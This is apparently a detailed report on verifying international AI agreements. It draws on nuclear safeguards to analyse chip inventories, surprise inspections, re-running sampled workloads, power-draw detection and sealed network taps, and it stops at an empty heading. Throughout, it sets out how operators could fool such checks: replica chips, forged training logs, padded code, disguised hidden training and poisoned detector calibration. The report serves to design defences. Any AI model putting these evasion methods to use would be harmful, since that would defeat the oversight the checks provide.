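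For exports, the regulation does require something like the advance declarations at Daejeon. An operator that sends fuel outside the European Union must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing it. The rule applies to consignments above a certain size. For uranium enriched to 4%, that size is 625 kg, less than two of the assemblies in the earlier example contain. Inspectors then know the planned packing date and can ask the operator why it packed an assembly early.

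### Has the scheme reduced inspection work?

Osabe and Okamura projected that random visits, if carried out ideally, could reduce the number of inspections between stocktakings. The savings that others calculated for enrichment plants were also projections.

The IAEA used to inspect the Daejeon plant three times a year and now does so four or five times, counting the stocktaking. The random visits and the stocktaking each take about 30 person-days a year, for a total of about 60. Comparing this with the earlier effort would require knowing how long the old inspections lasted and how many inspectors took part.

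Some of the saving may have come at reactors. Jeon and colleagues write that once random visits are in place at the fuel plant, reactors no longer need special measures to stop the plant from borrowing their assemblies. South Korea had 24 power reactors in 2021, so even a small reduction in inspection effort at each could outweigh one or two extra visits to Daejeon, but nobody in these accounts has measured that reduction.

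The European results are mixed. Finland reported in the survey that unannounced and random inspections had reduced the number of joint visits by the IAEA and Euratom. In Belgium, the number fell after the country began trials of unannounced inspections in 2016 and 2017, then rose in 2019, which its authorities attributed to new projects and more transfers of nuclear material. In France, Euratom's inspection effort at power reactors has grown by about 60% since it introduced unannounced visits there in 2013. Calvez and colleagues found no logical pattern in how countries used these inspections or in how the workload changed.

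These figures cover many kinds of plant, and countries do not count inspections in the same way. Japan reported about 400 IAEA inspections a year in the survey, while the IAEA counted 279 for 2019. A difference that large could easily hide any reduction in inspections at a handful of fuel plants.

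## Declared chip inventories and surprise visits to data centres

Under several proposals for AI agreements, data centres would declare their chips much as fuel plants declare their uranium, and inspectors would check a sample. Chips are easier to check than fuel in that most of them stay in the same rack for years. But they are harder to identify, because a serial number is only a label, whereas a neutron detector responds to the uranium inside a fuel assembly.

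### Why an agreement might count chips

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that an agreement should track these chips because they are physical objects, governments can restrict access to them, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI progress, are harder to track, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). If a government knew where nearly all the chips were and could confirm that they were doing permitted work, it could be fairly sure that nobody was secretly developing a dangerous model.

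Counting chips could serve several purposes. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to enforce such controls with a licence record for each high-end chip and visits to check the chips' locations against declared inventories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests random audits of a chip register, so that a regulator could trace a missing chip to its last registered holder. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further by having inspectors continuously verify how declared clusters use their chips.

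### What an operator would declare

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) adapts the nuclear stock list most directly to data centres. A nuclear plant's list gives the type, quantity, form and location of all its material, and any changes since the last report. In Krawec's "hardware inventory report", a data centre would list its chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. The operator would send the report confidentially to a verification body, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA.

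Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low because no central body can compel companies to report. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year, but they assume strong political will, whereas Krawec judges the institutions that exist now.

A single government can also demand inventories without waiting for an international body, if it controls something the operator wants. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already does this. Foreign data centres that it has approved to receive American chips under a special programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

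A twice-yearly list would be a poor mailbox, however, because an operator could explain a missing chip by saying that it had left since the last report. Baker's version has states regularly update the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip. To do the job of the Westinghouse mailbox, the updates would have to record events soon after they happened:

| Event | Fuel assembly | AI chip |
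|---|---|---|
| Birth | The plant finishes the assembly | The chip arrives at the data centre |
| Change | The operator amends the accounting data | The operator moves the chip to another rack or changes its network connections |
| Death | The operator packs the assembly | The operator removes the chip for repair, storage or destruction |
| Shipment | The assembly leaves the plant | The chip leaves the site |

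Network connections belong in the declaration because the same chips can work as one large machine or as many small ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a rule under which groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Each group could still answer users' text queries, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know which chips the operator had linked.

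These entries would take little work. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, or slightly more than one a day, compared with the roughly 15 events a day that the Westinghouse plant declared.

### Borrowing the mailbox by name

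Baker mentions the IAEA's nuclear "mailbox declarations" and suggests a similar rule for chips. Data centres and storage sites would have to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Without this rule, an operator could say that any chip inspectors asked for had just left. The suggestion takes up one footnote in an appendix, which Baker offers as proof that such a system could work and not as a policy recommendation.

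The appendix describes three kinds of inspection, all preferably at short notice and on random dates. In the first, inspectors pick identifiers from the declared list and ask to see those chips. In the second, they search the building for chips that are not on the list, because checking listed items cannot reveal an undeclared chip, just as it cannot reveal an undeclared uranium cylinder. In the third, they examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

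Scher and Thiergart propose the same basic routine, in which operators report their chips and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample is present. They would add cameras and checks on everything that enters or leaves the building. They consider this technically possible today but politically difficult, because it would give foreign inspectors access to some of a country's most sensitive facilities.

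### The three conditions, applied to chips

Inspectors could trust a sample of fuel only if the items were available, had been declared beforehand and were not altered after selection. Availability is much less of a problem for chips, because most of a data centre's chips are there on any given day, like the forty cans of plutonium in their store. Inspectors could therefore sample from nearly the whole stock on every visit. A holding period would matter mainly at warehouses and for chips passing through.

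Chips under repair are an exception, because inspectors can't reach a chip on a workbench in another city. But few should be away at once. If 450 chips a year were sent out for 30 days each, about 37 would be absent at any time, so an operator that reported 1,000 chips under repair would need to explain why. Scrapped chips need a separate check. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that the operator store old chips until they are obsolete.

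The second condition, prior declaration, requires a list that the operator can't edit once it knows of a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security has records from export licences and filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these show the total shipped over time, not what is at a site now. If a customer had bought 100,000 chips and now declared only 99,000, the bureau could see the difference but couldn't tell whether the other 1,000 had gone to a legitimate buyer last week or to a forbidden one last year.

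Preventing changes after selection is probably harder at a data centre than at a fuel plant, because one person can carry a chip, while moving a fuel assembly takes a crane. Baker therefore suggests posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the building during a visit, to check anything taken out of a room they have not yet inspected.

### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing or have been replaced by something else. Each entry that inspectors check at random has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 entries are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The sample-size formula for uranium cylinders also gives 300.

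The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 10,000 of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would still be enough, but if only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000. The parties to an agreement therefore have to settle how many missing chips would matter, as the IAEA did for uranium when it defined a "significant quantity".

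Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that as chips become more powerful and algorithms more efficient, a violator needs fewer chips to train a given model, so inspectors have to sample more. Baker calculates that in an extreme case, where 10,000 of the world's 2.5 billion chips are enough for a violation, inspectors would have to check about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection.

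The burden on a single site is light. Baker conservatively assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, the data centre would lose 30,000 chip-days to 300 checks, or 0.08% of its yearly capacity.

The chance of proving a violation is slightly lower than the 95% chance of finding a false entry, because honest inventories also contain mistakes. If clerks had recorded one serial number in 200 wrongly, 300 checks would turn up one or two errors even at a site where nothing was missing. Inspectors would have to investigate each error, as they did at Portsmouth, and their main evidence would be the operator's record of repairs and moves.

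### When the false entries are clustered

Clustering makes no difference if inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the whole list. But they would then have to visit 300 places in a very large building, and might be tempted to check everything in a few places instead.

Suppose each server holds eight chips and the inspectors check every chip in 38 randomly chosen servers, about 300 chips in all. If the missing chips are spread out, one to a server, the inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the missing chips come from 125 whole servers, the chance falls to 32%. If they all come from one of ten halls and the inspectors visit only one hall, the chance is at most 10%.

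The operator decides where the gaps are, so the inspectors should plan for the worst arrangement. They could still limit the work by checking one chip in each of 300 servers drawn from the whole site. A quick count of all the servers would also help, since 125 missing servers would be noticeable unless something had taken their place.

### When serial numbers can be copied

In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged that three men had conspired to send servers with restricted chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men staged thousands of non-working replicas where that company was supposed to be storing the real servers. The replicas were allegedly there for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and some were used later for an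 inspection by the US Department of Commerce. No court had yet tested these allegations.

If all 1,000 false chips are replicas with the right serial numbers, inspectors who read only labels will find none of them, whether they check 300 chips or 30,000. If 500 chips are missing and labelled copies have replaced the other 500, inspectors who check 300 have a 78% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

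Inspectors therefore need a test that depends on the chip itself. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets a working chip prove its identity by answering a challenge, a process called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. They also advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, look for signs of tampering on labels, and compare the staff they meet with names submitted beforehand. They recommend the staff check because one of the defendants allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

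Attestation has to include chips whose labels look right, because inspectors who attested only doubtful cases would miss a good copy. In the example, attesting a random 50 of the 300 chips would give a 39% chance of exposing the substitution, and a 95% chance would require attesting all 300. Attesting chips in storage would also mean unpacking them and switching them on, which takes longer than reading a label on a box.

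Attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think that current chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a determined state with physical access to them, and that better ones would take at least two years to develop. Until then, inspectors should also examine the chip physically and test whether it can do the work of the declared model.

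### How much notice is too much

Once a declaration is fixed, an operator cannot edit the list to hide missing chips, but could still refill the racks before inspectors arrive by bringing the chips back or borrowing others. As at a fuel plant, the notice has to be too short for the operator to do either. Attestation would expose borrowed chips, because their keys would not match the declared identities, but it would not show that the original chips had been away if they were returned in time.

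Inspectors should also keep the sample secret until they are in the building. If they announced the visit a day ahead, the operator would have to restore all 1,000 missing chips to be safe. If they also sent the list of 300 serial numbers, the operator would have to restore only the missing chips on that list, about three.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The bureau would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Inspectors would not have to travel, and staff could take their time examining each chip. The weakness is that the request tells the owner which few chips it has to produce. Meeting the deadline shows that a chip was in a permitted place only if it could not have been brought back in time from a prohibited one. Chips fit in hand luggage, so two days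 may be long enough to fly them back from another country.

Inspectors would also have months to notice the absence of chips taken for large-scale AI development, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. If an operator removed 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for three months and then returned them, four visits a year on independent random dates, with 300 reliable checks each, would have a 66% chance of finding at least one missing chip. At the Daejeon fuel plant, where doctored assemblies might leave after three days, four visits a year gave at most a 26% chance of detection.

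### Cameras first or visits first

Cameras could record chips being removed on days without inspections. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database from Uppsala University to compare 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensor networks, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

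The three conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backstop. Anomalies in the data would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. The most important facilities would also receive routine visits.

The comparison covers what treaties provided for and doesn't measure which methods caught violators. Institutions may also use more remote monitoring because of what they monitor. An organisation that monitors the whole world for nuclear explosions needs remote sensors, while two countries counting each other's missiles can send people. The Georges Besse II enrichment plant is better evidence because continuous measurement replaced monthly visits at the same site.

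Location checks on data-centre chips are similar to the plant's scales. A chip can answer a signal from a server at a known location, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within two milliseconds puts it within 300 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

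The method works only for chips that are switched on and connected, and it depends on the same secret keys as attestation. Video can be faked, since AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a compliant server room. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as more effective than video but too expensive for routine use. They would start with location checks and send inspectors to high-risk sites or where something looked wrong. If only anomalies triggered visits, an operator that could deceive the remote system would never be inspected. With a few random visits to sites with clean records, such an operator could still be inspected.

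Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspectors to be hard to recruit. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors might need a senior engineer's expertise to judge whether a cluster's wiring matches its declaration, though not to count chips.

### Chips at sites nobody declared

Every check described so far starts from a site the operator has declared. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The safeguards of the time were designed to verify declared material, not to find secret plants.

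Hidden data centres may be even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and a violator could spread its chips over several small sites and link them. They think a search for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. If smaller sites mattered too, they would track the chips from the factory onwards.

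That would amount to a material balance for chips. The number made, minus the number destroyed, should equal the total in all the declared inventories. Unlike uranium, chips come in whole numbers, so in principle the two figures could match exactly. The opening stock is hard to establish, because millions of AI chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them. For every million chips, a 1% uncertainty is 10,000 chips, the smallest number that Baker assumes would be enough for a serious violation.

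Inspectors would have to rely on tips to find much of what declarations and surprise visits miss. Baker finds that in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart also rely on whistleblowers.

### Chips that are all in place

An inventory does not show what the chips have been used for, even if every chip is where it should be and no hidden sites exist. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task, in which the verifier confirms that the declared uses are true and account for all the computing the known data centres could have done. A data centre that answers customers' questions and one that trains a forbidden model can have the same chips in the same racks, so an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers would find that all 300 matched at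 both.

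## Declared AI workloads checked by re-running a random sample

Inspectors could check what a data centre's chips have been doing by asking the operator for a log of its computing jobs, or workloads, and re-running a random sample. If a job gives the result recorded in the log, the entry is probably true. Researchers call this re-execution, and they call the operator the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. Computations suit this check better than fuel assemblies do, because the operator can save everything needed to repeat them. But re-running a sample from the log can expose only false entries. To find work that the operator left out, the verifier has to account for nearly everything the chips could have done, which recent measurements suggest is much harder.

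### What the operator would declare

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a program adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. In inference, the finished model responds to users' requests. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare their weights, data and code, along with intermediate results and information about hardware use. A log that allows re-runs would contain roughly the following:

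| Entry | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The training program and its settings | The program that runs the model |
| Data | The batches, in the order of use | The requests, grouped as the chips processed them |
| Saved states | Copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints) | The version of the weights in use |
| Random seed | The number that determines the program's random choices | The same |
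| Result | The next checkpoint | The responses |
| Chips and times | Which chips did the work, and when | The same |

These records include some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the operator would at first send the verifier only a short cryptographic fingerprint (hash) of each part of the log, which commits the operator to the record without revealing it. These hashes serve as the mailbox declarations. In the scheme Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the operator produces the records only later, inside a secure facility, where they must match the hashes. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a million of them fit into 32 megabytes.

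The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would check chip use partly through workload declarations and re-runs. If the checks cannot give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off.

### From proving ownership to proving compliance

Jia and co-authors devised the basic method in 2021 to settle disputes about who had trained a model. The owner keeps the training data and a series of checkpoints as a record. The verifier confirms that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them. If the new weights are close enough to the saved ones, the record passes. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that pass this check.

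Shavit adapted the method in 2023 to rules on AI training, where forgery is a bigger threat. An operator hiding a forbidden run knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to disguise it. Therefore, in his scheme, software built into the chips saves a hash of the weights in memory at random moments, and the operator must later supply a training record that leads to exactly those weights. The scheme could also require the operator to commit to its settings and data before training begins, when nobody knows which weights the chips will hash.

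Shavit assumed that each chip saves one such hash every ten days on average. Inspectors would then have to examine 771 of an operator's 100,000 chips each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Such a run would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested defences against forged records. They had the operator use verifiably random starting weights and data order, and checked whether each checkpoint had "memorised" the data it had just been trained on, as genuine checkpoints tend to do.

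### What a matching result proves

Baker and colleagues extend this work to inference and to other computing, such as physics simulations. They ask the verifier to establish that the record of a declared job is faithful, meaning that running the job gives the declared result. The record must also be unique, meaning that the operator could not in practice have produced such a record without running the job.

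A successful re-run shows only that the declared code and data produce the declared checkpoint. An operator could hide a finished set of weights in its "training data" and submit a program that copies them over the old ones. Every re-run would then match, although no training took place. The verifier therefore has to examine the code as well. Genuine training code calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to divide their code into standard parts that can change the weights only in this way.

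An operator could also join the records of two different training runs into one log. Only the segment where they meet would be false, and in a log of a million segments, 300 random re-runs would have a 0.03% chance of hitting it. To find it, inspectors would need to check every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

A random data order defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of data. But the order cannot be fixed in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. The verifier would then have to check how the model generated the data.

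Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are rules of thumb backed by only limited experiments, and that someone may invent a forgery that passes them all. But an operator that forges its record takes a risk, because it has to commit to the record before it knows what the tests will be. Shavit notes that the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. If the operator has to keep its records, the verifier can also retest them when better methods exist.

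### One audit, from declaration to verdict

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers with eight chips each. For 1,000 hours, about six weeks, it only answers users' requests. The operator logs each server's work in one-hour segments, a million in all, and sends the verifier the new segments' hashes every hour.

Server 412 spends one of those hours training an undeclared model. To fill the gap in the log, the operator generates responses for that hour with a much smaller model and declares them as its main model's output.

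After six weeks, the verifier draws 300 segments at random. The operator brings their full records and the main model's weights to a secure facility that both sides trust, where software checks the records against the hashes. If the false segment is in the sample, the operator can no longer replace its responses with genuine ones, because those would not match the hash from weeks before. The software then re-runs the recorded requests on the main model, using the same type of chip, seed and grouping of requests. The responses soon differ from those in the record, so the segment fails, and only the verdict leaves the facility.

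The operator might instead have copied the record of an honestly declared hour from another server. The copy would pass a re-run, so Baker and colleagues would also have the verifier search for duplicate work and require it to be rare.

When a segment fails, the verifier should ask the operator for an explanation before counting it as a violation. If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier can draw more segments from the same servers or the same days. Baker and colleagues also describe further steps, such as letting selected people read the records and, in extreme cases, demanding that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. One false segment in a sample of 300 would suggest that roughly 3,000 of the million segments are false, though the true number could be much lower or higher.

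### How many re-runs, and what they cost

The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, so the number of re-runs depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the log. If 1% of the million segments are false, 300 random re-runs have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If only 0.1% are false, 300 re-runs have a 26% chance, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. The sample-size formula for uranium cylinders gives these figures for logs of different sizes:

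| Segments in the log | False segments | Re-runs for a 95% chance | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 260 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 295 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 300 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 29,500 | 3% |

In the example, each segment represents eight chip-hours, so 300 re-runs take 2,400 chip-hours, compared with 8 million for the original work. Ten servers in the trusted facility could finish them in 30 hours. Finishing 3,000 re-runs would take 300 hours, or about 12 days.

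Whether 1% is a reasonable target depends on what an operator could do with that much computing. At this site, 1% is 80,000 chip-hours, or about 3,300 chip-days. Shavit calculates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, would take about 3,600 days on one H100 running at full speed. Baker and colleagues are concerned with much larger projects, for which a coarser check would be enough.

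Checking training takes more computing than checking inference, because all the chips work on one job. Suppose the site uses its 8,000 chips for a single training run of 1,000 hours and saves a checkpoint every hour. The log then has only 1,000 segments of 8,000 chip-hours each, and the 260 re-runs add 26% to the computing. Shavit points out that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

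Saving checkpoints more often makes the segments shorter. With one every ten minutes, the log has 6,000 segments, and the re-runs add just under 5%. But a checkpoint can take up terabytes. Baker and colleagues price storage at $45 per terabyte and computing at $2 per chip-hour. At those prices, 6,000 one-terabyte checkpoints would cost $270,000, or 1.7% of the $16 million run. A million would cost $45 million, almost three times as much as the run.

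Storage is hardly a concern for inference. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' data for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. But the operator has to keep the records until the verifier has drawn its sample, so the storage period corresponds to the residence time at a fuel plant.

### When honest chips disagree

The same job can give slightly different results when it runs twice, even on the same chip. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. If a computer rounded each result to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would give 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 when the two fours were added first. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, which can finish in a different order each time. A tiny difference can change one word of a response and then everything after it. In training, the differences build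 up from step to step.

Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation in inference and a remedy for each. For example, some models send a request to different parts of the network depending on which other requests arrive with it, so the verifier has to re-run the whole group. Rounding differences disappear if the model calculates with whole numbers or if the software fixes the order of the sums. Hardware errors remain, but the studies they cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation.

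*EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference system that produces identical output every time. Operators must use exact versions of the drivers and other software and switch off every function whose results can vary. The verifier then only has to check whether two outputs match byte for byte.

Where exact repetition is impractical, the verifier can measure how much a result differs from the expected one. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method in which the operator and the verifier share the random seed, which leaves an honest operator little freedom in choosing each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers tested whether the method could detect an operator that secretly compressed its model's weights to four bits each, which it might do to save computing power for something else. With 300 tokens of output, the chance that a random dishonest sample looked more suspicious than a random honest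 one was above 0.999. A variant that also compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

However, an audit needs a very low rate of false alarms per segment. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed by chance, an honest site would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 re-runs, and a 95% chance in 3,000. Repeating the suspicious segments helps. In the procedure described in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), the verifier runs a job several times and compares the median difference with an agreed tolerance, so one unlucky run does not decide the result. But if the tolerance is too wide, a small falsification will pass no matter how often the verifier repeats the job. When a job depends on something outside the data centre, such as a live web page, the operator saves a copy of what the job received for use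 in the re-run.

There is less evidence for training. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, so exact repetition is possible even at that scale. They also report that random variation in some training experiments on other hardware was small compared with the signs of a forged record.

### A facility that both sides trust

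To re-run a job, the verifier needs the operator's model and data, which the operator will not want a rival government to see. The operator fears theft if the job is re-run on the verifier's computers, but the verifier can't be sure that the results are genuine if it is re-run on the operator's.

Baker and colleagues propose a facility where the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the operator supervises their use and controls the room around them, including every cable, storage device and person that leaves. The room may need metal shielding to block radio signals. Much information can go in, but only a small amount, such as a pass or fail result, comes out.

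Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort, and one of their schemes combines such a facility with special verification hardware in the data centres. Cryptographic proof of training might reduce the need for re-runs, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places it among the least mature of 20 mechanisms.

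The size of the facility depends on what it checks. It would need about 390 chips to complete the re-runs of the 8,000-chip training run within another 1,000 hours if the training run saved checkpoints every ten minutes, and about 2,080 if it saved them hourly.

Users' requests raise a separate privacy problem, because they may include medical or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. The verifier could also pick from the hashes soon after they arrive, so that the operator needs to keep only the chosen records. But the verifier must wait until the work is finished, because an operator that learns the choice earlier can do only the selected jobs honestly.

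### Work missing from the log

The operator could also have left server 412's hour of secret training out of the log. No sample would then include it, just as no sample of declared cylinders includes uranium that was never declared. The verifier would have to look for it by compute accounting, comparing the declared work with the total the chips could have done.

In the example, the verifier knows from the chip inventory that the site has 8,000 chips, so the log must cover 8 million chip-hours. If the operator deleted an hour, the log would be one segment short. To hide the secret work, the operator has to declare the server idle for that hour or overstate how long other jobs took. According to Scher and Thiergart, the verifier can leave some chip-hours unexplained, as long as it shows that they are too few for a violation.

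Exaggerated running times are difficult to detect because chips rarely work at full speed. Their utilisation, the share of their peak speed that goes into useful operations, can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues calculate how much time a job should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

If an operator declares a utilisation of 40% but actually achieved 50%, it needed only four fifths of the declared time. At the example site, that would leave 1.6 million chip-hours for secret work. The verifier can guard against this by assuming that every job ran as efficiently as possible, but then an honest operator with inefficient software can't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve their software.

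An operator could also pad its code with useless calculations that it never ran. The declared number of operations would then be too high, even though the re-run gave the right answer. Baker and colleagues consider other tricks for inflating a job, but they think padding is the hardest to counter.

### What a power meter adds

A meter on the power supply might provide a limited check on how much work the operator declares. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range in energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip.

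They calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared number format. For declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in a faster 8-bit one, their formula comes to

hidden share = the smaller of h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while the hidden operations that need the least energy use 0.51 each. An operator can run the declared work using little energy, let the verifier assume it used more, and use the difference for hidden operations. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws apart from its calculations. The last expression is the limit set by time, with a factor of 2 because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast.

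The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the hidden share is 1.16, so a meter alone might miss more operations than the chip could do in the declared format if it did nothing else. This is an upper limit that an operator may not be able to reach. But in a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of an honest run while hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it should have used. This narrows the 1.09-picojoule range in the formula to an assumed 0.05 picojoules and lowers the limit on the hidden share to 0.34. The method only works if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the job, and no way of observing that speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1, and re-running adds almost nothing to the accounting.

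The figure falls to 0.071 if the hidden work has to use as much energy as two realistic AI calculations that the three measured, which rules out the lowest-energy operations, since those only multiply zeros. Also excluding power levels that occur only when a chip is cold lowers it to 0.059. If that held for the whole 8,000-chip site, which they did not test, about 470,000 chip-hours could still go unnoticed, more than five times what it took to train GPT-3. By comparison, 300 re-runs would probably expose 80,000 chip-hours of false entries.

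Power readings are more useful for showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses simulated power data to look for this rhythm in workloads declared as inference. Over a long training run, the test caught most attempts at concealment within a day. The only method that weakened it was varying the amount of real work in each step.

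*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that relies more directly on declarations. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia chip during declared work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idling. The test used one small model, and the hidden training was not adjusted in response to the detector.

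The method also depends on the operator making the reference recordings honestly. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level, the software missed one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign of a fault. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the problem. A verifier would have to watch the operator make the recordings and then test the software with planted examples that closely resemble hidden training.

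## Sealed records of data centre traffic, opened at random

An operator that writes its own log of computing jobs can leave some of them out. Two designs from 2026 would add a record that the operator does not write. A device on the data centre's cables would take fingerprints of all the traffic while the computers run, and the operator would store the traffic. The verifier would later pick random pieces to check. The recording looks cheap and feasible, although nobody has built a full version. Deciding what to do when an honest operator's record fails its check looks much harder.

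### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes taps on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. In June, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published a broader plan by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which covers the process from the tap to the verdict. It is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes.

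The taps are on the outside cables because a secret computing job is of little use if its results can't leave the building. The taps don't stop such a job from running, but if the operator has to trace all outgoing data to declared jobs, it has no easy way to get an undeclared job's results out.

The outside cables also carry much less data than the ones between the chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 chips sends users about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, including packaging, that is less than one gigabit per second, which a cheap network card can handle. A site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second.

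### One request, from the cable to the verdict

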